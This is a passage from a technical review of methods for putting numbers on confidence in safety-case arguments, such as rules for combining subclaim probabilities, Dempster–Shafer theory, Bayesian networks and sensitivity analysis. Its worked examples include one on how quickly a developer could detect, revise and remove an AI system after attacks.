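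Simulated panels were more clearly useful for finding faults in the questions. In a study of ransomware, the simulated and human panels gave consistently different answers to one question. Lorenz and Fritz read the reasoning and found the question was ambiguous. When they clarified it and ran the simulation again, the difference disappeared. Reconvening the human experts would have been slow and expensive.

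### Which inputs can meet the facts

How far a developer can trust an input depends more on whether anyone will ever find out if it was right than on whether it came from tests, people or models. The inputs in the running example differ greatly in how well they can be checked.

| Input | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Staff can remove the system within one day | Unannounced drills |
| Revision of the safety case takes five days | Timed exercises with invented attacks |
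| Detection takes one day | Investigation of when past attacks really began |
| Test exercises represent real attacks | Comparison with real attacks, once enough have happened |
| Managers would order a shutdown | A real emergency |
| The list of attack scenarios is complete | An attack missing from the list, which could only prove it wrong |

The first two are easy to check, and a developer who has run enough realistic drills barely needs an expert's opinion about them. Detection is harder because the records are biased. Barrett and colleagues note that attackers sometimes exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone notices. Attacks that nobody discovers don't enter the records, so the average detection time will look shorter than it is.

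For the last two inputs, the developer can only check how well the person or model does on other questions. Cooke's calibration questions, the Metaculus questions and the cybersecurity tasks are all checks of this kind. Each relies on a side-claim that skill at questions with known answers carries over to questions without them. Lorenz and Fritz treat passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for reliability, since an estimator that passes may still be wrong about the questions that matter.

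Developers could build better records of their assessors' accuracy by asking them to write down a probability before each drill, audit or test, and scoring it afterwards. Within a year or two, they would know whether events of that kind happened 95% of the time when assessors said "95%". They would still have almost no evidence of how accurate assessors are when they give a 95% probability that managers would withdraw a profitable model.

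## Whether the methods of combining probabilities give believable results

A developer who has good probabilities for the subclaims still has to calculate how much confidence they justify in the main claim, and the answer depends heavily on the rule used to combine them. Suppose a claim has three subclaims, and reviewers are 90%, 85% and 80% confident in them. Bloomfield and Rushby list seven ways to combine such figures, with results from 55% to 99.7%.

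| Rule | Calculation | Result | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | Every subclaim must be true, and nobody knows how the doubts relate |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | Every subclaim must be true, and they are independent |
| Conditional chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | Every subclaim must be true, and each figure assumes the earlier subclaims are |
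| Simple average | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 | Each subclaim covers a separate, equally important part |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 | Each subclaim covers a separate part, and some parts matter more |
| Largest figure | 0.90 | 0.90 | The subclaims support the same claim but overlap completely |
| Product of doubts | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 0.997 | The subclaims support the same claim in independent ways |

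The lowest result leaves 45% doubt and the highest leaves 0.3%, so a developer who picks the wrong rule could understate the doubt by a factor of 150.

### When every subclaim has to be true

Imagine 100 safety cases with these same three figures, and suppose the figures are accurate. The first subclaim is false in 10 of the cases, the second in 15 and the third in 20. If no case has more than one false subclaim, then 45 cases have a false one and 55 have none. If some cases have two or three, fewer than 45 cases have a problem. Confidence that all the subclaims are true is therefore at least 55%, however they relate to one another. For any number of subclaims with doubts d₁ to dₙ, the rule is:

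confidence that all are true ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ), or zero if that is negative

The chance that all three subclaims are true also has an upper limit. The third is false in 20 of the 100 cases, so all three can be true in at most 80. Nobody can reasonably be more confident that every statement in a list is true than that the least likely one is. The rules in the table that give more than 0.80 must therefore be measuring something other than the chance that every subclaim is true.

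The product rule is exact when the subclaims are independent, which means that learning whether one is true gives a reviewer no reason to change their confidence in the others. Out of 100 cases, the first subclaim is then true in 90, the second in 85% of those, and the third in 80% of the remainder, so all three are true in about 61.

Multiplying the subclaims' probabilities assumes that the subclaims are independent, which is a strong assumption. Barrett and colleagues point out that in the running example the same team and budget may support detection, revision and removal. If the team is very good, all three subclaims are likely to be true together and the product is too low. But if the three jobs compete for the same few people, success at one could make failure at another more likely. The product would then be too high, so a developer can't treat it as a cautious estimate.

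The conditional chain allows for dependence between subclaims. Assessors give their confidence in the second subclaim assuming the first is true, and in the third assuming the first two are true. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, these assumptions raise the second and third figures to 0.89 and 0.95. The chain is always correct under the rules of probability, but assessors have to answer harder questions.

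Barrett and colleagues wrongly state, in deriving the sum of doubts, that the chance of at least one subclaim being false equals the sum of the doubts if the doubts are independent. It equals the sum only if no two subclaims can be false together. For three independent subclaims with the figures above, the chance is 38.8%, not 45%. The mistake doesn't affect their results, because they use the sum only as a bound. But a reader who believed them might abandon the sum when subclaims share a team or a budget, even though it is still a valid bound there and the product may not be.

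### The seven-day claim

Barrett and colleagues illustrated the calculation with made-up figures for the running example. They multiplied confidence in each subclaim, given its evidence, by confidence in the side-claim about that evidence. For instance, they multiplied 80% confidence that removal takes one day, given a successful test, by 70% confidence that the test represents real conditions, to get 56%.

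| Subclaim | Given the evidence | Side-claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection takes one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 48% |
| Revision takes five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% |
| Removal takes one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 56% |

The three doubts add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives a lower bound of zero, which doesn't mean the claim is false. The upper limit is more useful. Confidence that all three subclaims are true can't exceed 48%, so the argument wouldn't be strong even with the most favourable relationship between them. Multiplying the three confidences gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%.

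Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exactly right here because of how Barrett and colleagues worded the subclaims. Revision takes five days *from detection*, and removal takes one day *from the point when the safety case fails*. The figures for revision and removal are therefore already conditional on the earlier stages going as planned, so multiplying them is the same as using the conditional chain.

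This works if the assessors understood the question that way. The wording specifies when the timing starts for each subclaim, but not what to assume about the other subclaims. An assessor who learned that the company detects every novel attack within a day would probably think better of the company, and might then be more than 81% confident about revision. To get the right figure, the developer should ask, "If detection does take one day, how confident are you that revision takes five?"

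The calculation must also include the side-claim that there are no delays between the stages. Barrett and colleagues gave it 80%, which reduces the result to 17%. This figure is confidence that everything in the argument is true, and it may be lower than confidence in the seven-day claim itself. If detection took two days, revision three and removal one, the first subclaim would be false but the system would still be offline within a week. Barrett and colleagues treat the subclaims as necessary, although they mention that a quick revision could leave more time for removal. A developer could get a better estimate by timing the whole process in exercises instead of asking whether each stage meets its own limit.

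Multiplying the probabilities of subclaims and adding up their doubts both give very low confidence in long arguments. With 20 independent subclaims at 95% each, the product is 36%. Barrett and colleagues complain that this penalises thorough safety cases, since every added claim with any doubt lowers the total. However, if all 20 subclaims are necessary, the low figure is correct. The unfairness comes from comparing that case with a less detailed one that relies on the same assumptions without stating them.

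Bloomfield and Rushby once suggested raising some of the figures by hand to reward arguments built from small, careful steps. Barrett and colleagues object that this is subjective and makes the results harder to reproduce. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, partly because the results hardly depend on how the argument is organised.

### Several lines of support for one claim

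Sometimes a developer uses two methods to support the same claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the claim is that a program has no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging instructions that should never run. Reviewers are 95% confident in the claim based on testing, and 90% confident based on static analysis, in which software examines the code without running it. If the methods fail independently, the chance that both fail is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence in the claim rises to 99.5%.

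If testing already deals with every concern that static analysis would, adding static analysis leaves confidence at 95%. The range of possible values is much wider when the individual figures are low. For two lines of support at 49% each, the product of doubts gives 74%, but the correct figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

Another problem is that reviewers usually have some confidence in a claim before they see any evidence. Suppose they start out 80% confident, which is odds of 4 to 1. Testing raises the odds to 19 to 1 (95%), a factor of 4.75. Static analysis alone would have raised them to 9 to 1 (90%), a factor of 2.25. If the two results are independent given whether the claim is true, the odds after both are 4 × 4.75 × 2.25, or about 43 to 1. That is 97.7% confidence, which leaves 2.3% doubt, more than four times as much as the simple rule gives.

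The simple rule goes wrong by counting the reviewers' initial confidence twice, since both the 95% and the 90% include it. If the reviewers had started at 50%, the two calculations would nearly agree. The rule is safe if 95% means the chance that testing settles the question by itself. But Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence in a claim as its probability given the evidence, which includes what the reviewers believed beforehand.

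### Averages over separate parts

A developer might instead divide a claim into subclaims by hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both together. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%, and multiplying by 99% confidence that the division is complete gives 89.6%.

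A weighted average of confidence in subclaims is correct when only one of the subclaims will matter. Suppose 95% of cyberattacks are conventional and 5% are novel, and a developer is 90% confident that the AI system wouldn't help with conventional attacks and 40% confident that it wouldn't help with novel ones. The weighted average is 87.5%, which is a sensible probability that the system wouldn't help with the next attack. But the cyber template's top claim depends on both subclaims, and confidence that both are true can't exceed 40%.

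Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their method departs far from the usual link between logic and probability. Their logical check requires every subclaim to be true, while their averages measure how much of the total concern the subclaims remove. Both are worth knowing, but calling the average "confidence" in the claim is misleading, because a decision-maker who reads "90% confident that all hazards are under control" will reasonably think the 90% refers to every hazard being under control.

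### Dempster–Shafer methods and Bayesian networks

Many of the techniques in the NASA study use more elaborate mathematics. An example by Ayoub and colleagues, based on Dempster–Shafer theory, combines two pieces of evidence that a hazard is rare enough:

| Evidence | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis (tracing how faults could cause the hazard) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
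| Testing | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

To combine the two sources, an analyst multiplies each figure in the first row by each figure in the second. A product counts as support for the claim if both figures are for it, or if one is for it and the other is undecided. These products add up to 0.66, and the same method gives 0.09 against the claim and 0.06 undecided. The remaining 0.19 comes from pairs in which one figure is for the claim and the other is against it. Dempster's rule discards these pairs and divides the other totals by 0.81 so that they add up to one.

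Discarding contradictions can hide serious disagreement. Graydon and Holloway added operating records that showed the hazard happening far more often than the limit allowed. They assigned these records weights of 0.05 for the claim, 0.90 against and 0.05 undecided. Combining them with the earlier evidence gives 0.326 for and 0.660 against. The undecided part falls to 0.014, even though about 74% of the weight was contradictory. An engineer with good test results and a bad operating record would want to know which was wrong, and would probably be more uncertain than before.

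Researchers have proposed many replacements for Dempster's rule. Bloomfield and Rushby take this as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply Dempster-Shafer theory. They consider the theory plausible for weighing evidence but poorly suited to the logical steps inside an argument.

In a Bayesian network, an analyst fills in a table for each statement, showing how likely it is for every combination of true and false among the statements it depends on. The network can therefore represent a shared cause, such as one team's skill affecting detection, revision and removal. A safety argument's diagram doesn't usually show such connections, so software can't build a good network from the diagram alone. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building one by hand for the steps where dependence is complicated, and using simpler rules elsewhere.

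### The counterexamples

In several of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, a change that ought to matter a great deal barely moves the result:

| Change to the argument | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence for one of 21 hazards turns out to be worthless | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Operating records contradict the evidence for one of 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| Confidence in one of four safety requirements falls from very high to very low | 0.988 | 0.973 |
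| Confidence that the hazard list is complete falls from 85% to 0.1% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

The first two results come from Ayoub and colleagues' technique, which averages support across hazards. For 20 of the 21 hazards, the evidence was a formal proof with a support figure of 0.8. Graydon and Holloway supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into the proving software for one hazard and cut its figure to 0.05. With equal weights, each hazard contributes less than 5% of the total, so the cut barely changes the average. In a real system, that one hazard could still cause an accident, however well the developer had handled the other 20.

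The third result comes from Zeng and colleagues' technique, which spreads belief over several levels of confidence. The figures are the share of belief at the highest level for the claim that the system is safe. They imply very high confidence in safety even though one of the four requirements has almost no support.

The hazard-list example uses Zhao and colleagues' Bayesian network. The network starts with 90% confidence that the developer has eliminated the two known hazards, then estimates the chance that eliminating them is enough to call the system safe. Zhao and colleagues take this chance from a table they called "very arbitrary". It is 80% if the hazard list is incomplete and the missing information was obtainable, and 100% if the information was unobtainable, as if a hazard nobody could discover were harmless. Confidence can therefore never fall below 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, however poor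 the list is.

Another network, from the SERENE project, failed because it considered the frequency of failures separately from their severity. Graydon and Holloway applied it to two imaginary systems with the same sets of frequencies and severities, paired differently. The most common failure was trivial in one system and catastrophic in the other, which made the second system's total risk about a million times greater, but the network gave both the same result.

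Graydon and Holloway also tested what happens when an engineer describes the same hazards differently. They took the case with one worthless proof and merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, which left three hazards. They reported that support for the safety claim fell from 0.765 to 0.079.

That figure appears to be a mistake. With equal weights, the technique's formula gives the average of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, which is 0.555. Dividing their sum by 21, the old number of hazards, instead of 3 gives 0.079. Graydon and Holloway said the merged argument would fail Ayoub and colleagues' test, which compares uncertainty with support. But with the correct division, uncertainty is 0.075 instead of 0.868, so the argument would probably pass.

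The objection still holds in a weaker form, since a fall from 0.765 to 0.555 is still large for a change of labels. A technique by Yamamoto has the same problem: merging hazards lowered its rating from 1.85 to 1.25 on a scale from −2 to 2. The inventors' examples weight hazards equally, and better weights would prevent these falls. If the merged hazard keeps the combined weight of the 19 it replaced, the average stays at 0.765.

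### Bloomfield and Rushby's replies

Bloomfield and Rushby repeated in the March 2026 summary that their method is not susceptible to these counterexamples. Their defence relies mainly on the soundness check, in which reviewers would notice the worthless proof, judge its subclaim unsupported, and stop before calculating anything. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that, without this check, their averages would give a high result when one subclaim among many is very weak.

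The reply works well for a subclaim with 5% support. It would also stop the running example, because reviewers who were only 48% confident about detection could hardly judge that subclaim true. A subclaim at 60% is harder to judge. If 19 others are at 95%, the simple average is 93%, compared with 95% if all 20 were equally strong. Reviewers get this reassuring total if they accept the weak subclaim and no total if they reject it, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether they think 60% is enough to call something true. A fixed cut-off would make their decisions more consistent, but the soundness check would then also depend on a confidence figure.

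Bloomfield and Rushby add that probabilities help reviewers find subclaims that are true but weakly supported. Probabilities do help with this, but reviewers can see a low one, such as 60%, as soon as an assessor writes it down, without combining it with others. Averaging it with higher probabilities makes it harder to see.

The soundness check also does little to guard against the combined effect of many small doubts. Suppose reviewers are 90% confident in each of 20 subclaims. Every subclaim passes the check, and the average confidence is 90%. But if the subclaims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is only 12%, so the average is badly misleading for a claim that needs all of them.

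Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example in which regrouping subclaims changes the average confidence. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, because a good argument divides naturally into parts. They also say that splitting a subclaim would lower the confidence in each part. If a developer divided one test campaign into ten smaller ones, each would justify less confidence than the whole.

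That is true of evidence but not of claims. If a developer is 95% confident that a design eliminates all ten hazards, they must be at least 95% confident that it eliminates each one. To keep the average at 72.5%, their confidence for each hazard would have to fall to about 75%. The weighted formula solves this problem if the ten smaller claims share the weight of the original, but a developer without good information about weights is likely to use the simple average, which doesn't solve it.

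### When a side-claim fails

Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about the hazard list partly succeeds. They treat the list's completeness as a side-claim and multiply confidence about the known hazards by confidence that the list is complete. With 90% confidence about the known hazards, the result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% when it is 99.9%. If confidence in the list were 0.1%, the result would be 0.09%, although reviewers would have rejected the argument long before confidence fell that low. These results vary with confidence in the list much more than Zhao and colleagues' do.

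0.09% is a reasonable probability that the argument is correct, which the formula for overall risk requires. The formula has a separate term for the risk when the argument is wrong. But 0.09% is not a believable probability that the system is safe, because a system can be safe even if its hazard list is incomplete. Someone who reads 0.09% as confidence in safety is assuming that a wrong argument always means an unsafe system.

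The same assumption produces a strange result in the example of unreachable code. Testing and static analysis together gave 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose 90% confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent, and multiply to get 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But testing alone gave 95%, so by this calculation adding static analysis reduced confidence. If the side-claim is false, static analysis might add nothing, but testing would still give 95%. A better calculation is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The soundness check wouldn't prevent this problem, because nothing is wrong with the argument.

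*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) also argues that multiplication treats side-claims wrongly. It argues that if the justification for a step fails, the conclusion becomes uncertain, not false. The paper uses three values (true, false and uncertain) and calls a claim true or false only when the knowledge behind it is strong. Strong knowledge requires consistent evidence, an uncontroversial interpretation, trusted sources and sound methods. Any remaining uncertain claim or defeater makes the top claim uncertain too, even if the evidence elsewhere is strong.

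Hafver and colleagues also give a version with probabilities. If A is the support from the subclaims and B is the side-claim, then:

P(claim) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B))

The 0.5 represents complete ignorance. For the distrusted hazard list, the formula gives 50%, compared with 86% from Zhao and colleagues' network and 0.09% from multiplication. That seems the most sensible of the three for someone who knows nothing else about the system. In the running example, however, the three subclaims give 22%, and adding the 80% side-claim about delays oddly raises the result to 27%, because the formula moves any weak claim towards 50%. Hafver and colleagues advise against using the formula for a different reason. They think the numbers would look more precise than the underlying knowledge can support. They have not yet tested the three-valued method on real safety cases.

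### Making every link explicit

Herd and colleagues offer a more general solution. For every link between a premise and a conclusion, they ask for two judgements: how believable the conclusion is if the premise is true, and how believable it is if the premise is false. With ordinary probabilities, this is:

P(conclusion) = P(premise) × P(conclusion if premise is true) + P(premise is false) × P(conclusion if premise is false)

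The disagreement over side-claims is about the value of the last term. Bloomfield and Rushby's multiplication sets it to zero, Hafver and colleagues' formula sets it to 0.5, and in the example of unreachable code it should be 0.95. No single value suits every argument, so it helps to require assessors to choose one and justify it.

Herd and colleagues also require the argument's author to say what kind of reasoning each step uses. If every subclaim is necessary, the method multiplies. If any one subclaim is enough, it uses a rule similar to the product of doubts. If several sources inform the same claim, it uses *fusion*, which combines their belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

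Independent and dependent sources require different kinds of fusion. For example, suppose two assessors have each watched eight successful shutdown drills. The formulas for counting test results give each assessor a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. If they watched different drills, there were 16 in total, so combined belief rises to 0.89 and uncertainty falls to 0.11. If they watched the same eight, the combined figures should stay at 0.8 and 0.2. Both calculations are easy, but choosing between them requires knowing which drills each assessor watched.

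This approach blocks some of the counterexamples without a separate soundness check. If an author correctly labels a list of hazards as all necessary, one worthless proof lowers the overall result. An author who chose the wrong label could still hide the problem, but a reviewer could see that choice and challenge it.

Herd and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small argument with three pieces of evidence. They assume a belief of 0.95 in each conclusion if its premise is true, and complete disbelief if the premise is false. Even with total confidence in all the evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because every link adds some uncertainty. With more realistic evidence, belief falls to 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty, so most of the missing confidence comes from unsettled questions rather than evidence against the claim.

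The method still depends on assumptions about independence, and it needs many judgements. The small argument used to demonstrate it has six links from premises to conclusions, so it requires 12 conditional judgements in addition to the three about the evidence. The demonstration uses the same pair of values for every link, but in a real safety case assessors would have to estimate separately for each link how likely the conclusion is to be true when the reason given for it is false.

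## Whether sensitivity analysis finds weak evidence

An assessor who doesn't trust a calculated total may still learn something by changing the inputs, which engineers call sensitivity analysis. If more confidence in one claim would barely change the result but more confidence in another would change it a lot, the developer knows where extra work would be most useful. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, accepted that numerical estimates of confidence are controversial, but thought they could help engineers find the weak parts of an argument. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could calculate a trustworthy total, but still saw value in "what if" experiments. These experiments are only useful if engineers learn something from them that they would have missed by reading the argument carefully.

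### Changing one input at a time

The assessor first writes down a best estimate for each input and a range of values it could reasonably take. The assessor then recalculates the result with one input at the bottom of its range and again with it at the top, keeping the others at their best estimates. After doing this for every input, the assessor ranks them by how much each one changed the result. A bar chart of the ranking, with the longest bar at the top, is shaped like a funnel, so engineers call it a tornado graph. If more than one rule for combining the inputs could be right, the assessor should repeat the exercise with each rule.

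Guiochet and colleagues demonstrate this on an argument in which two independent sources support one claim. The sources might be testing and formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. The assessor assigns a confidence to each source and to the inference from that source to the claim. The best estimates below give 85.7% confidence in the claim. Guiochet and colleagues vary every input from 0% to 100%.

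| Input | Best estimate | Result at 0% | Result at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the tests | 80% | 49.0% | 94.9% |
| Inference from the tests | 90% | 49.0% | 89.8% |
| Confidence in the verification | 70% | 72.0% | 91.6% |
| Inference from the verification | 70% | 72.0% | 91.6% |

The graph ranks inputs by influence and puts confidence in the tests first, although testing is the better supported of the two sources. The most influential evidence in a safety case may also be the strongest, so an assessor looking for places to improve should look only at how far the result could rise. How far it could fall shows where an error in the evidence would matter most.

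Guiochet and colleagues also tried the method on a 65-node argument about a rehabilitation robot, and the software produced a tornado graph within a few minutes. They were testing whether the method was feasible, and they don't report that it helped anyone find a weakness in the robot's safety case.

They note that the graph doesn't show which inputs are easiest to improve and that it misses the effect of changing several inputs together. The second limit could be serious here. Confidence is 49% without the tests, 72% without the verification, and zero without either. If the tests and the verification relied on the same mistaken specification, the developer could lose both at once, and no bar on the graph would show that.

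### The seven-day claim

In the running example, multiplying the confidence values for detection, revision and removal gives 21.8%. The table shows how much the developer could gain by improving one of them.

| Subclaim | Current confidence | Product with ten more points | Product if the subclaim were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 48% | 26.3% | 45.4% |
| Removal | 56% | 25.7% | 38.9% |
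| Revision | 81% | 24.5% | 26.9% |

Detection matters most on both measures, but this ranking is only the order of the subclaims from lowest confidence to highest. Adding ten points to one figure raises the overall figure by a tenth of the product of the other two, and that product is always largest when the lowest figure is the one raised, so the assessor could have ranked the subclaims this way without calculating anything.

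The order could also easily change. The 48% for detection comes from made-up figures of 60% and 80%. If Barrett and colleagues had written 70% instead of 60%, detection and removal would have tied at 56%. Few assessors could explain why they chose 60% rather than 70%, so the developer shouldn't give much weight to a gap of 0.6 points between the two results.

Changing the width of the ranges can also change the order. An assessor with good records of detection times might put confidence in detection between 43% and 53%. The same assessor might have little idea what managers would do in an emergency, and so put confidence in removal anywhere from 20% to 90%. The product then runs from 19.5% to 24.0% as detection varies and from 7.8% to 35.0% as removal varies, which puts removal far ahead.

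This second ranking seems more useful because it draws attention to the open question about managers. But it does so only because the assessor already knew this was the biggest uncertainty and chose a wide range to match. An overconfident assessor would have chosen a narrow range, which would have made the bar for removal short. Cooke and colleagues found that experts often make this mistake.

Accounting for effort could reverse the order again. Raising the figure for removal by ten points might take a single unannounced drill, while raising the figure for detection by the same amount might take a year of work on the monitoring system.

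### When the rule changes the ranking

Suppose reviewers are 90%, 85% and 80% confident in three subclaims, and the developer can raise one of these figures by five percentage points. The best one to raise depends on how the subclaims support the main claim.

| Rule | Starting result | Gain from improving the 90% subclaim | Gain from improving the 85% subclaim | Gain from improving the 80% subclaim |
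|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 61.2% | 3.4 points | 3.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Sum of doubts | 55% | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Weighted average (weights of 50%, 30% and 20%) | 86.5% | 2.5 points | 1.5 points | 1 point |
| Product of doubts | 99.7% | 0.15 points | 0.10 points | 0.075 points |

The developer gains most by improving the weakest subclaim under the product, and the strongest under the product of doubts. Under a weighted average, the ranking depends only on the weights, so it would be the same if the 80% were 20%.

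Under the product of doubts, the developer should work on the best evidence first, because adding five points removes half the doubt about a 90% subclaim but only a quarter of the doubt about an 80% subclaim. If the developer could instead halve the doubt about any one subclaim, all three choices would be equally good. Under the product of confidences, halving the doubt would make the weakest subclaim's lead much larger, with a gain of 7.7 points against 3.4 for the strongest. The assessor should therefore test a change that resembles what the extra work would achieve.

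The rule has to fit the argument, so a developer can't just try every rule and pick the ranking they like best. Trying several rules makes sense when nobody knows how closely the subclaims are related. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest doing this when it is unclear how much two sources of support overlap, and investigating further if the answer makes a big difference.

For the seven-day claim, only better detection can raise the upper limit of 48%. Under the cautious rule of summing the doubts, raising any one subclaim by ten points would still leave the result at zero. A developer who used only this rule would conclude that none of these improvements was worth making.

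Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the product of the confidences and the sum of the doubts as warning signs. If 20 subclaims each have 95% confidence and one falls to 60%, the average drops only to about 93%, but the product drops from 36% to 23%. The larger drop makes the weak subclaim harder to overlook, though a reviewer could also find it by reading down the list.

Sensitivity analysis is useless with some formulas. In the NASA study, some techniques barely responded to worthless evidence, so an assessor using one of them would wrongly conclude that the evidence didn't matter. Some inventors now check for this problem. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) presents Certus, a method in which assessors express belief in words such as "very high". Diemert ran every combination of Certus's nine levels of belief through small arguments and confirmed that belief in a claim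 falls when its support weakens, except where a rule deliberately considers only the strongest or weakest item.

Sensitivity analysis is a sensible check, but a result can move in the right direction without moving far enough. Under one of the standard rules in Certus, a claim is rated "uncertain" if one of its two supporting claims is "certain" and the other is "reject", even when both are necessary and the claim should therefore fail.

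### A network for software testing

Bloomfield and Rushby's most detailed "what if" exercise uses a Bayesian network to assess how much it shows when a program passes its tests. The result depends partly on the test oracle, which is whatever engineers use to decide whether each test output is right, because a bad oracle may let wrong outputs pass.

In the network, the specification has a 99% chance of being correct. The program has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is correct and a 50% chance if it is not. An incorrect specification also makes a bad oracle almost certain. A correct program always passes with a good oracle and half the time with a bad one. An incorrect program has a 5% chance of passing with a good oracle and a higher chance with a bad one.

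Bloomfield and Rushby then supposed that the program was incorrect, and found that it would still pass its tests 33.07% of the time. This is partly because a mistake in the specification can cause errors in both the program and the oracle. According to their tables, the oracle is bad in about 35% of cases where the program is incorrect, but in only 3% of cases where the program is correct.

The original safety argument assumed that the oracle was good. Since it is hard to assess an oracle directly, Bloomfield and Rushby added a requirement that the specification be testable, meaning that tests based on it are likely to reveal whether it is correct. In the network, 95% of correct specifications meet this requirement but only 20% of incorrect ones do. Testable specifications also lead to better oracles. With the requirement, an incorrect program passes 13.33% of the time instead of 33.07%.

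Confidence that a passing program is correct rises only from 99.49% to 99.85%. This removes about 70% of the remaining doubt, but someone who looked only at the confidence figures might think the requirement was hardly worth having.

Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked from the air" the probabilities in this example. The published results also don't follow from the published inputs. In their table, an incorrect program has a 30% chance of passing with a bad oracle, which would make the overall figure fall from 13.7% to 7.6%. The published results of 33.07% and 13.33% require a chance of about 86%, so either the table or the results must contain a mistake. The requirement helps in both versions, which supports the view that comparisons can be useful when absolute values aren't. But anyone who quoted the 33.07% as an estimate of risk could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

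A careful reviewer could probably have found the same weakness without the network. In the diagram of the argument, the oracle was an assumption with no supporting evidence, and it had the lowest confidence of any item, at 92%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that informal reasoning could have led to the same improvement. The aviation software standard DO-178C already includes an instruction to "ensure that each low-level requirement can be verified". The network helps mainly by making engineers think about what the program and the oracle have in common, which the diagram doesn't show.

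### Doubts that affect several branches

Safety arguments usually branch like a tree, and evidence in separate branches may depend on the same person or equipment. A real incident led Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna to study this problem in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (2025). After issuing a safety case, engineers discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it, in many parts of the argument.

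Hobbs and colleagues propose labelling each piece of evidence with the people who produced and approved it, the equipment they used, and the relevant dates. A program can then lower confidence in everything that shares a label and recalculate the result. They tried this on an invented 105-node safety case for a train control system. The program flagged a 29-page report because somebody had approved it less than three hours after it was submitted. When the program lowered confidence in everything that person had approved, confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68%, because the same person had approved almost all the verification reports.

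This example comes closest to showing something that a reader might miss, because a reviewer who works through an argument branch by branch could easily overlook that the same name appears in most branches. This can also happen in the running example, where one team may be responsible for detection, revision and removal. Lowering confidence in all three by ten points each would reduce the product from 21.8% to 12.4%, about twice the drop that any one of them could cause alone.

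However, much of the benefit comes from the labels. A list of approvers, sorted by how many reports each had signed, would have revealed the problem without any confidence figures. The calculation adds an estimate of how much those reports matter. Hobbs and colleagues treat their inputs as starting points and compare ratios, which they say avoids false precision. But the size of the fall still depends on how far the program lowers confidence in each doubtful approval, and somebody has to choose that amount. Hobbs and colleagues also admit that an approver could defeat the check by leaving a report unread for a couple of days before signing it.

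### Choosing which doubt to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues use a form of sensitivity analysis to decide the order in which a developer should investigate defeaters. The order matters most when the AI system is already in use, because a slow investigation exposes people to the risk for longer.

They would start with doubts about the reasoning, because these could undermine the logic of the argument. After those, they would take the doubts that would force the widest changes if they proved justified, since such changes could make other work obsolete. Each remaining doubt gets a score:

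score = (w_P × probability + w_I × impact) / (w_E × effort)

Probability is the chance that the doubt proves justified. Impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the developer ruled the doubt out. Effort is a rating from 0 to 1 of how much work the investigation needs. The developer chooses the three weights. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the formula with made-up values for two doubts about the seven-day claim, setting every weight to 1.

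| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks can go undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Staff don't follow the shutdown procedure under pressure | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The developer should therefore investigate detection first. But impact is the only part of the score that comes from sensitivity analysis, and it hardly affects the total. Without it, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81, and detection would still come first. Barrett and colleagues note that the impact values are about ten times smaller than the probabilities, and they advise developers to test different weights.

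The formula also adds impact to probability, and the sum has no clear meaning whatever the weights. Impact measures the benefit of ruling a doubt out, while probability is the chance that the doubt is justified, in which case the developer doesn't get that benefit.

A developer who wants to find out with the least effort whether the argument fails would do better to score each doubt by its probability divided by effort, because one justified doubt is enough to leave the main claim unsupported. Starting with detection takes 0.6 units of effort, plus another 0.8 to check the shutdown procedure in the one case out of four where the doubt about detection is unfounded. That averages 0.8 units, compared with about 1.0 for starting with the shutdown procedure. These averages assume that the doubts are independent, as Barrett and colleagues' formula does. They point out that in practice a single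 test may settle two doubts, or one doubt may become more likely if another is justified.

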